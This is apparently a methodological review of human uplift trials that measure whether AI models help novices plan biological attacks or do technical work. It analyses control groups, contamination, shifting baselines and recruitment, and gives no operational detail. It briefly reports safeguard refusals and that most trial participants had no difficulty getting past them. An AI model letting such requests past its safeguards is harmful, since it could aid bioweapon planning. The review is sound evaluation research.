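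Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. They compared their reasons at a two-day meeting before submitting final scores. RAND then combined each plan's biological and operational scores by taking their geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is strong on one and weak on the other.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
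|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one (p = 0.64 for the 12 ordinary teams, not all 15). None of the plans was satisfactory, and RAND concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

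With so few teams, the study could only have detected a large effect. RAND's published t-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the data are compatible with the model having made plans noticeably better.

The control condition also had only one team per scenario. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and it scored lowest of the four control teams. RAND suspected that it had underperformed. Without scenario 4, the teams with a model would trail the internet-only teams by nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.22.

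The teams' accounts help explain why the models added so little. Model A refused many detailed questions, and one team reported that it "defaulted to using Google instead". The study thus measured the models together with their safeguards. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers. The teams with a model also had the internet, so when the model didn't help they could still use what the control teams were using, which would tend to make the scores more similar.

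The two extra teams with operational experience scored 2.12 and 1.25 with a model, among the lowest scores, compared with 3.57 for the ordinary internet-only team in the same scenario. The black cell, the extra team skilled with language models, had the highest score, 5.24. None of the three extra teams had an internet-only counterpart.

The black cell's lead is also less secure than it looks. The team started late, and only four experts graded its plan, without the meeting that lowered the other teams' scores by more than 0.5 points on average. A similar reduction would put it below the best ordinary team's score of 5.11. RAND found that the black cell succeeded on the biology mainly by reading the academic literature diligently and did not rely on the model. That skill would have been just as useful in the control group, so the strength of an internet-only control depends on how well its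 members can search and read.

Walsh argued that the findings were not conclusive, and RAND itself recommended further monitoring. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that newer models could already guide motivated users. They had no control group, so their argument does not overturn the 2024 result. A model can give good guidance that the user could have found elsewhere, and RAND used internet-only teams to test for this.

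### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

The trial Zhang reported in February 2026 found a much larger effect with newer models. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran it with SecureBio and university researchers. The trial compared novices who had several models with novices who had only the internet, on eight biology benchmarks, or sets of tasks. All the work was done on computers.

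The participants formed two cohorts:

- Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Each person alternated between working with AI and working without it.
- Forty-seven people with a science or engineering background and some programming experience took on longer coding and design tasks. Most did one task, either with AI or without it.

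The treatment group could use models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design exercise.

Novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang's main result is that they were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and is larger than the uplift ratio whenever AI helps. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, by the trial's estimate. If the control score is exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a score of 18% with AI, an uplift ratio of 3.6, and the ends of the interval correspond to uplift ratios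 of about 2.4 and 5.3. The uplift difference is about 13 percentage points, and the novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

The uplift varied between tasks. In one coding exercise, the treatment group scored 0.778 and the control group 0.167. In another, everyone in both groups scored zero.

The results on most of the benchmarks came from ten novices, a small sample. Each served as their own control by alternating between conditions, but as in any crossover design, what they learned from a model could have carried over to the questions they answered without it.

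The web was unusually helpful for two of the benchmarks because their questions were online in full, and a few participants found them. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one benchmark, and on the other they asked participants not to look at the answers.

#### The task with a reading pack

The control group scored 0.582 on Long-Form Virology and the treatment group 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. For this task only, the researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the underlying method. Zhang suggests that the models could help less because participants had to read the paper rather than search the literature. Scale AI gives the same explanation in its summary.

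This explanation is plausible because the models consistently found the right literature when they worked on the task alone, without the paper. A novice who already has the paper gains nothing from that ability. If the explanation is correct, one well-chosen document can be a stronger control than the whole web, and the usual order of controls from weak to strong does not always hold.

The trial did not test the explanation, because no group attempted the task without the paper. Only about 15 people took part, and their instructions accidentally left out a required section. The models may simply have been less useful for this kind of work.

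#### One treatment group, three yardsticks

The researchers also compared the novices with experts and with the models working alone. All four scores are available for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical work with pathogens. The novices with AI scored 0.413.

| Compared with | Yardstick's score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 0.104 | +31 points | 4.0 |
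| Experts with only the internet | 0.310 | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Models working alone (average) | 0.411 | 0 points | 1.0 |

Novices with AI scored four times as high as novices without it, somewhat higher than experts, and no higher than the models alone. All three comparisons are correct, but only the first measures uplift. The score for the models alone suggests that the novices contributed almost nothing of their own on this test, but it does not reduce the uplift, because the control group did not have the models.

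Results varied by test. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for the control group and 0.222 for experts. On a test of molecular biology methods, they scored 0.253, below both experts (0.325) and models alone (0.492). On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, they scored 0.278, above the best model alone (0.211). Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

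The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the same kind of question. Some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

Participants' written answers hint at what the models added beyond web access. Corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common with AI, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. How often people did their own research did not change significantly. Human tutors also correct mistakes, so a control group with a human helper might have closed part of the gap.

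Safeguards had less effect than in RAND's study. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them.

### Rival models as the comparator

The Scale AI and SecureBio trial estimated what a collection of models added to web access, so it cannot show what any single model added. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through and the researchers made it available, but only 11% of participants used it. To measure Opus 4's separate contribution, the trial would have needed a control group with access to all the other models.

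Someone deciding whether to release a new model might well want to know how much it adds to the tools people already have. Gupta and colleagues describe the control in Amazon's study as "existing public tools", meaning internet access, but the public tools of 2026 include chatbots. A control group that can use the best models already on the market is closer to what people have.

The case for such a control is that withholding a new model gives up its benefits and prevents little or no harm if anyone can already get the same help from a competitor. Google uses the same reasoning in its framework to judge the remaining risk. The argument is strongest when the rival model has downloadable weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computer, because nobody can recall those files. It is weaker when the rival is an online service, because its owner could later add safeguards or withdraw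 it.

The objection is that risk can then grow through a series of steps, each too small to count. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed at some dangerous task with only the internet, and that each new model, from any developer, raises that rate to 1.3 times what it was with the previous model. Suppose also that a safety rule requires action when the uplift ratio reaches 2.5.

| Release | Success rate with the model | Ratio to the previous model | Ratio to the internet-only control |
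|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 29% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The fourth model exceeds the limit if the control group has only the internet, but no model exceeds it if the control group has the previous model, even though the success rate has nearly quadrupled. If two developers alternate releases, each can truthfully report that its model added little to what the other had already released. Neither has broken a rule, and no single release looks like the one that should have been stopped.

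The two comparisons are compatible, and a study with three groups can report both. Let T be the score with the new model, R the score with the web and a rival model, and W the score with the web alone. The total uplift then splits into two parts:

T − W = (T − R) + (R − W)

In the invented study with the four control groups, the new model accounts for 10 points (60 − 50) of the 30-point difference (60 − 30), and earlier AI accounts for the other 20 (50 − 30). The corresponding ratios multiply instead of adding (2.0 ≈ 1.2 × 1.67). A developer could use T − R when deciding about its own release and T − W when asking whether AI as a whole has made a task dangerously easy.

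Using a rival model as the control usually requires a larger sample, because the gap to detect is smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 40 people in each group, compared with nearly 400 for the gap between 60% and 50%. A study of the usual size with a rival-model control will therefore often find no significant uplift, even if the new model adds something. If that result is enough to clear a release, developers have an incentive to choose the strongest comparator and the smallest sample.

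A developer also can't avoid the expense of an uplift study by citing benchmark scores for a rival's model. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, people with models often did worse than the same models alone, and the gap varied from test to test. Finding out how much the rival's model already helps novices takes an uplift study, which the rival may never have run or published.

The stepwise problem seems to me a decisive reason not to use rival models as the only control. The argument about withholding a model is sound for a single release, but safety thresholds are supposed to detect when a capability has become dangerous, and a capability does not become safer because two companies have it. A control without AI, fixed at a stated date, shows the total uplift. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools and Anthropic's example of a world with 2023 models both do this in principle. A rival-model group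 is then a useful addition because it shows how much each release contributed.

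## AI in the control group and baselines that move with time

A control group without AI is only useful if its members work without AI, and that has become hard to arrange. Search engines now answer questions with AI, and almost every participant has a phone that can open a chatbot. The tools people use by default also change from year to year, so a control group that was realistic in one study may be out of date in the next.

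### How AI reaches the control group

Participants in the control group can get help from AI without breaking any rules. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, so an ordinary search may show them a model's answer first. A model may also have written the pages further down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about both problems and suggests keeping the control group away from certain search engines or websites. That works better against the summaries than against the pages, because a filter can find an AI Overview by its place on the screen, but an AI-written blog post about growing cells looks much like a human-written one.

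Participants can also ask a chatbot at home. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the May 2026 version of RAND's interview study, quotes a practitioner who contrasts this with drug trials, where control patients probably can't get the drug. The study distinguishes contamination from spillover, in which AI help reaches the control group indirectly, often through other people. For example, a student with the model might explain its advice to a friend in the control group.

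Spillover is most likely when participants share a classroom, laboratory or workplace. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people interact, for example by assigning whole classes instead of individual students. This makes the estimates less precise. Ten classes of 20 students give less information than 200 unconnected students, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results.

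### Keeping AI out

Each countermeasure leaves a gap, and most make the study less like real life.

| Countermeasure | What it can miss | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI sites and search features | AI-written pages, participants' own devices | Participants lose ordinary tools that happen to include AI |
| Supervised rooms and fixed hours | Use at home | Participants can't work in the evenings or with other people |
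| Screen recording | Other devices | People may work differently when someone is watching |
| Usage logs | Anything outside the study's own platform | Small, because logging leaves the task unchanged |

Active Site's laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, combined several of these measures. Its 76 control participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks. They worked behind the study's firewalls on laptops and phones it supplied. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home. In exit surveys, only four control participants admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions.

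That is a low rate if the answers were honest. The tradeoff was a limited picture of what a novice can do in two months, since a determined person would also read in the evenings.

Scale AI and SecureBio used lighter controls. Zhang reports that control participants searched with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and that the study platform logged every call to the models it hosted. The researchers could not rule out AI use elsewhere but thought it unlikely. Most participants on the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers, so the researchers thought they had little reason to cheat.

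Paskov and colleagues describe a basic trade-off in motivating the control group. Incentives that imitate real-world motivation also tempt participants to break the rules, while weaker incentives may leave them with little reason to try hard.

Checking recordings takes a lot of labour. For its trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, labelled 143 hours of programmers' screen recordings by hand, to see how they spent their time rather than to catch cheating. This covered only 29% of the hours worked. At Active Site's average attendance, recording its 76 controls would have produced more than 11,000 hours of video. A study could instead check a random sample, which might also deter some cheating.

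### How contamination dilutes uplift

Let W be the success rate without AI and T the rate with it. Suppose that a random share c of the control group secretly uses AI and gets its full benefit. The control group's measured success rate is then a mixture:

C = (1 − c)W + cT

Subtracting this from T gives the measured uplift difference:

T − C = (1 − c)(T − W)

If controls who break the rules and use AI do as well as the AI group, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the share of controls who followed the rules. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it. If a quarter of the controls use AI, the control group scores 25% instead of 20%. The difference falls from 20 points to 15, and the ratio from 2.0 to 1.6.

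| Share of controls using AI | Control score | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| 10% | 22% | 18 points | 1.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 15 points | 1.6 |
| 50% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

Contamination distorts large ratios most. If the true ratio is r and a share c of the controls use AI, the measured ratio is r ÷ (1 + c(r − 1)), which can never exceed 1 ÷ c. With a quarter of the controls using AI, the expected ratio stays below 4 however much the model helps. Contamination can also hide that a model has crossed a safety limit, since a true ratio of 3 is measured as 2.5 when 10% of the controls use AI.

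In a safety test, this error makes a model look less dangerous than it is. It also makes any uplift harder to detect. A study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 40% and 20%, but about 150 in each group for the gap between 40% and 25%.

If researchers know c, the share of controls who got AI's full benefit, they can correct for the dilution by dividing the measured difference by 1 − c. In Active Site's cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, a difference of 13.5 points. If the four controls who admitted using AI got its full benefit, c is about 5% and the corrected difference is about 14.3 points. Admitted cheating therefore reduced the measured difference by only about 0.8 points, though some participants may have cheated without admitting it.

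The correction assumes that control participants who cheat are a random sample of the control group and gain as much from AI as the treatment group does. A student who asks a chatbot only one question probably gains less, in which case dividing by 1 − c overcorrects.

Measured uplift also shrinks when people in the treatment group ignore the model. If a share n of the group does so, the measured difference becomes (1 − c − n)(T − W). Some of Active Site's AI group used almost no AI, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. A study of the effect of giving people access to a model should include those who barely use it, but a study of how much the model can help a keen user should not.

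### Why removing rule-breakers can add bias

Excluding controls who cheated by using AI only works if they are typical of the control group. Suppose that 20 of 100 controls would have succeeded without AI, that 25 of the 100 cheat, and that the researchers catch and exclude all 25. The treatment group's success rate is still 40%.

| Who cheats | Cheats who would have succeeded without AI | Score of the remaining controls | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
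|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random quarter | 5 of 25 | 15 of 75 (20%) | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Mostly struggling students | 1 of 25 | 19 of 75 (25%) | 15 points | 1.6 |
| Mostly able, ambitious students | 10 of 25 | 10 of 75 (13%) | 27 points | 3.0 |

If the struggling students cheat, excluding them leaves a control group that is stronger than average. The treatment group keeps its struggling students, who had no need to cheat, so the model looks less helpful than it is. In this example, the error is as large as if the researchers had ignored cheating by a random quarter of the control group. If the strongest students cheat, excluding them makes the model look more helpful than it is.

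The usual safeguard is to analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to and, as a check, also report the results without those who broke the rules. Active Site did this, and excluding the four control participants who admitted using AI did not change any of its conclusions.

Excluding people for poor attendance mattered more. Among all 153 participants, the difference in cell-culture success was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, and p fell to 0.025. People who keep attending for eight weeks are not a random subset, and having a model could itself affect who gives up, so the result for all participants is safer to rely on.

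### What practitioners have run into

Little published evidence exists on how often control participants cheat, so the experience of people who run these studies is useful. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts in July and August 2025 and interviewed 16. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them in biology, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and nearly all were based in the United States. The interviews show which problems researchers meet, but not how common each one is.

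The practitioners described very different control groups. Some allowed only basic internet search, while others provided human experts or alternative software. One practitioner pointed out that every control group has some technology, and gave the example that programmers already had code-completion software before the AI coding assistant Copilot.

Paskov and colleagues rate the choice of control and contamination and spillover as familiar difficulties that standard trial methods no longer handle adequately. They rate those methods as still largely able to handle interpreting results across models and time, which seems optimistic. Medicine faces a similar problem when the standard treatment improves, but a placebo given today is the same as one given ten years ago, and the standard treatment rarely changes as fast as AI models do.

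The remedies they collected include:

- State which tool or way of working the AI replaces, and agree on standard sets of control resources for common settings.
- Restrict devices and websites, and keep the groups apart through staggered schedules or by recruiting people from different places.
- Monitor the control group's use of AI, and reward participants for following the rules instead of relying only on catching them.
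- Offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.
- Use the interaction logs to adjust the analysis afterwards.
- Study products that companies release in stages, and compare people who already have the tool with people who don't have it yet.

An amnesty is probably most useful for estimating c. The practitioners suggested using it to decide whose data to exclude, but excluding data brings back the bias described above. Staged releases don't require anyone to give up a tool they already have, but people waiting for one company's model can still use another's.

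### Which year's tools should the control group have?

Baseline drift can change a model's measured uplift even if the model stays the same. In the invented figures below, researchers test one model three years in a row. Participants get better at using it, as one of RAND's interviewees expected. People limited to old tools do no better than before, but people using whatever tools are common that year improve as ordinary software gains AI features.

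| Year | With the model | Old tools | That year's usual tools | Uplift over old tools | Uplift over usual tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 44% | 20% | 29% | 24 points | 15 points |
| 3 | 48% | 20% | 38% | 28 points | 10 points |

Measured against old tools, uplift grows by 8 points. Measured against the usual tools, it halves.

A **control fixed to a past year** makes results from different years comparable. OpenAI uses 2021 tools as the baseline in its biology threshold. It also tracks a risk only if people couldn't have caused the harm with existing tools, and gives 2021 as an example of the cutoff date. A baseline that moves can hide rising total risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and one of RAND's interviewees compare to slowly boiling a frog.

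The main argument against fixing the baseline at a particular year is that the tools people use have changed since then. A new model can look dangerous for giving help that people already get from their search engine. And once several models have passed a threshold set against 2021 tools, a regulator learns little about what releasing another model would change from the fact that it also passes.

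A **control group that uses whatever is common today** shows what a new tool would change in practice. It also avoids contamination, because the researchers don't forbid any tools. In a spring 2025 trial in Turkey, described in a Hechinger Report story carried by KIRO 7, researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant designed for the national curriculum. The other teachers worked as usual and were free to use other AI tools.

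Over 10 weeks, students whose teachers had the assistant became slightly less motivated than students in the control group. Average achievement did not change, but achievement fell among students of teachers whose classes had been getting lower marks. Alp Sungu, the lead researcher, said the findings might understate the risks of relying heavily on AI-generated materials. The dilution formula supports this, since dilution shrinks measured harms as well as benefits. If some control teachers were also using AI-written lessons, the trial could have understated the gap between teaching with and without AI.

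The weakness of this control is that "common today" is vague and goes out of date. Two studies a year apart could both use it and give their control groups quite different tools, so researchers would at least need to record what the control participants used. A rule based on this control also has to specify whose AI counts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether a baseline should include a company's own systems or only those of its competitors. If it included the systems that competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

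A **control that uses the previous model** isolates what one release adds, but it can hide a large rise over several releases, as the sequence of small steps in the previous section showed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts this control for assessing a single release but warns against using it as a general baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparing open-weight models with existing tools, but cautions that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow, partly because later changes to the model can weaken its safeguards. It recommends agreeing in advance on what should trigger another test.

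Comparing a model with its rivals can also weaken a company's precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research centre GovAI, found that some safety frameworks allow a company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

The previous model may also be unavailable or hard to identify. One practitioner told RAND that a model had started to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Active Site's trial lasted only eight weeks, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 both came out during that time, and the AI group got access to them.

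*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Its own example of a "pre-AI" baseline is 2023-level technology, which allows chatbots, as does Anthropic's 2023 example. A "pre-AI" baseline therefore needs a date and a list of the tools it allows.

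### Can researchers still stage a pre-AI internet?

Researchers can remove AI from search. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes an experiment with 1,065 people in the United States in which a browser extension hid Google's AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group. The experiment sent other participants to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but some of them avoided it by adding a code to their searches that brought back the plain results. People may therefore evade an assigned tool even when it is AI, so researchers have to check compliance in both the treatment and control groups.

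Recreating the web of an earlier year is much harder. Researchers could limit the control group to archived pages from before a certain date, which would remove most AI-written text. But an archive wouldn't restore the search engine that ranked those pages, and a text-only archive would leave out video. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so a control group without it could be unrealistically weak.

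Researchers also cannot recruit people as they were in 2021. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it repeated its programming trial. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, 57 programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task.

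Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

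METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. It considered the results unreliable and likely to understate the benefit, and said that lower pay had probably contributed to the refusals. Its options for a redesign include shorter, more intensive experiments and giving everyone the same fixed tasks, so that programmers can't choose which ones to submit. It could also assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI, but that would probably discourage even more of the people who rely on AI from taking part.

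Novices in a biology laboratory may have less of a habit of using AI, but they are still affected by it. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in language models before assigning them to groups, so the future controls received it too. Between the second and eighth weeks, the controls became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced that the models helped.

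Researchers can give a control group today's internet without AI tools, but not the internet of 2021. When a threshold is based on 2021 tools, today's internet is a substitute that could bias the uplift estimate in either direction. Newer and AI-written pages might help the control group and make uplift look smaller, while people who have lost the habit of searching for themselves might do worse and make it look larger.

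Another option is to run a control group once, store its results and compare later treatment groups with them. This avoids recreating old conditions, but it gives up random assignment. If later participants are better students, or the laboratory has better equipment, the difference will look like uplift. Even so, stored results are better than an expert's guess at what the control group would have scored. Active Site planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8% of controls would complete the core sequence of tasks, and a separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0%, but only 6.6% did.

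## How participants are recruited, paid and kept in the study

Two studies can report different uplift because one hired contractors and the other recruited its own staff, even if their participants have the same training and their control groups have the same tools. The recruitment route affects participants' skill and motivation, and pay affects how hard they work and whether they stay until the end.

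### Where participants come from

University mailing lists, which Gupta and colleagues used for Amazon's study, reach many people cheaply, but most of them are students. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson and colleagues assume that college students will take part in most laboratory uplift studies, and expect them to be highly motivated and already know AI systems well. If so, a student trial will overstate how much a model helps an older person who has rarely used one.

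Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative sample is probably impossible. They recommend recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow, so that later researchers can study how different kinds of people use a model. A varied sample would serve that purpose best, but it would have to be much larger.

Firms that supply workers to AI companies are a quicker source of participants, and some of their workers already test models for a living. Scale AI reports that some of the non-experts in its trial with SecureBio had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. The trial's biology novices were therefore probably better than average at using AI. Recruiting such people is reasonable for estimating what a capable attacker could do, but the result overstates the gain for a typical member of the public.

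A developer's own staff are easy to vet, which matters when a trial uses a model without its safeguards. They are also likely to know the model unusually well, and they may care about the result. Some may want the model to pass so that the company can release it, while others may have joined to look for the kind of danger the trial tests for.

Professional networks are useful for finding experts, whom mailing lists and job platforms often miss, but these networks tend to bring in people who already know the researchers or share their interests.

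### Two recruitment pools in one trial

Few trials run the same experiment on people from different sources. Anthropic did so before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using some of its own employees and some participants from an outside company, Sepal. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the treatment group also had a version of the model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic published the results in the model's 2025 system card.

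| Recruitment pool | Control score | Treatment score | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal | 24% | 50% | 26 points | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 30 points | 2.1 |

The employees did slightly better both with and without the model, but the ratio was almost the same in the two pools. This matters because Anthropic set limits on both the ratio and the treatment group's average score. It judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Both pools were below 2.8. An average score of 80% would indicate that the model needed stronger safeguards, and a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The Sepal group scored exactly 50% and the employees scored 57%.

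One employee scored 91%. A few skilled users can do far better than average, and they may resemble a dangerous user more closely than the average participant does. However, Anthropic said that even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

The matching ratios are weak evidence that recruitment doesn't affect the ratio. Anthropic reported a spread of ±9 points in each control group and about ±20 points in each treatment group, but it did not define these figures or give the group sizes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a later Anthropic trial, for Claude 4, had groups of 8 to 10 contractors from Sepal and another firm, Mercor. If the earlier groups had nine people each and the spreads were standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the Sepal ratio would be about 1.4 to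 3.0, which includes values above the 2.8 limit.

### METR's first trial with programmers

METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited programmers through professional networks, online forums and direct messages to contributors to popular open-source projects. Fifty-one programmers filled in a survey, and METR narrowed them to about 20 who had a long record on their project and could take part. The results cover 16 people, who had worked on their projects for five years on average.

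Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. METR paid the 16 programmers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for forecasts, and they predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

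The recruitment rules probably contributed to this result, since METR chose programmers who knew their own code extremely well. METR found moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done most often, where they needed the least help. It warned against applying the result to newer projects or to programmers working on unfamiliar code.

Participants recruited under the same rules had uneven experience with AI. One of them, who maintains jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, described the trial on his website, domenic.me. He worked at Google, which barred him from using most outside AI coding tools at work, so he had tried them only on weekend projects. He doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown, because he thought the tools were easy to learn.

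METR has too little data to answer the question. It saw no improvement over participants' first 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used. The one programmer who reported more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. A second programmer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including him reduced the group's estimated gain to roughly zero.

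### People who will not work without AI

METR suspected from the start that heavy AI users might avoid a study that took AI away for half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he was unlikely to take part again for that reason.

The problem became much worse in METR's follow-up trial, where some programmers refused to take part and others withheld tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Ten of the 16 original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects.

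| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Better AI tools may explain much of why tasks went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. But the pay and the mix of tasks also changed, and only some of the original programmers came back. METR thinks programmers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

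Refusals can bias the estimate. Suppose every task takes ten hours without AI, and AI cuts that to six hours for half of all programmers but makes no difference for the other half. The true average saving is 20%. Now suppose 60% of the people who benefit refuse to join because they would have to do some work without AI, while everyone else joins. Out of every 100 programmers, the study includes 20 who benefit and 50 who don't, and the average saving it measures is about 11%.

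In general, if a share k of people save a fraction g of their time, the rest save nothing, and a share r of those who benefit refuse to take part, then:

Measured saving = kg(1 − r) ÷ (1 − kr)

Withholding tasks has the same effect among participants. If someone submits only the tasks that AI would barely speed up, the study records little gain for them.

This argument holds only if the people who refuse gain more from AI than those who agree. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because its participants were confident that AI was speeding them up while it was slowing them down. A programmer could refuse to give up AI because it makes the work less tiring, even if it saves no time.

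*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the follow-up data, gives METR's assumption some support. It estimates a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, compared with 5% on the other tasks. So programmers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up more, at least by late 2025. METR is probably right that its estimate is too low, but nobody can work out by how much from the tasks people chose to submit.

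### How pay affects effort

Researchers can pay participants a fixed amount, reward success, or reward speed.

A flat fee or hourly wage is simple and gives participants little reason to cheat, but someone who skims a few web pages and writes a weak plan earns as much as someone who works to the last minute.

A **bonus for success** rewards effort, but it also brings the temptation to cheat that Paskov and colleagues describe. 

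Such a bonus can reward each correct answer instead of complete success. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants in every condition earned 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer, with a minimum of 20.

A **bonus for speed** suits a study that measures time, but it can change the work. METR considered paying its programmers a bonus for each completed task so that they would work as fast as possible. It paid by the hour instead because a bonus might have led them to split tasks into smaller pieces or accept lower quality.

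Weak incentives can inflate uplift if AI replaces effort. Participants without a model have to read, compare and check sources, and those who don't care will stop early, while even a careless participant with a model can copy a decent answer. In a hypothetical study, 30% of controls succeed if they try hard and 10% if they don't, compared with 45% and 35% of model users, so uplift is 15 percentage points when participants try hard and 25 when they don't.

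| Pay | Share who try hard | Control score | Treatment score | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 50% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Bonus for success | 90% | 28% | 44% | 16 points | 1.6 |

The model is equally useful in both rows, but the flat fee makes it look more useful because idle controls lose more than idle users of the model.

The effect reverses if motivated participants benefit more from AI. They may ask better follow-up questions and catch more of the model's mistakes, in which case weak pay incentives would reduce the measured uplift. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. Copying from the model is easy when participants only have to write a plan, but not when they have to carry out an experiment.

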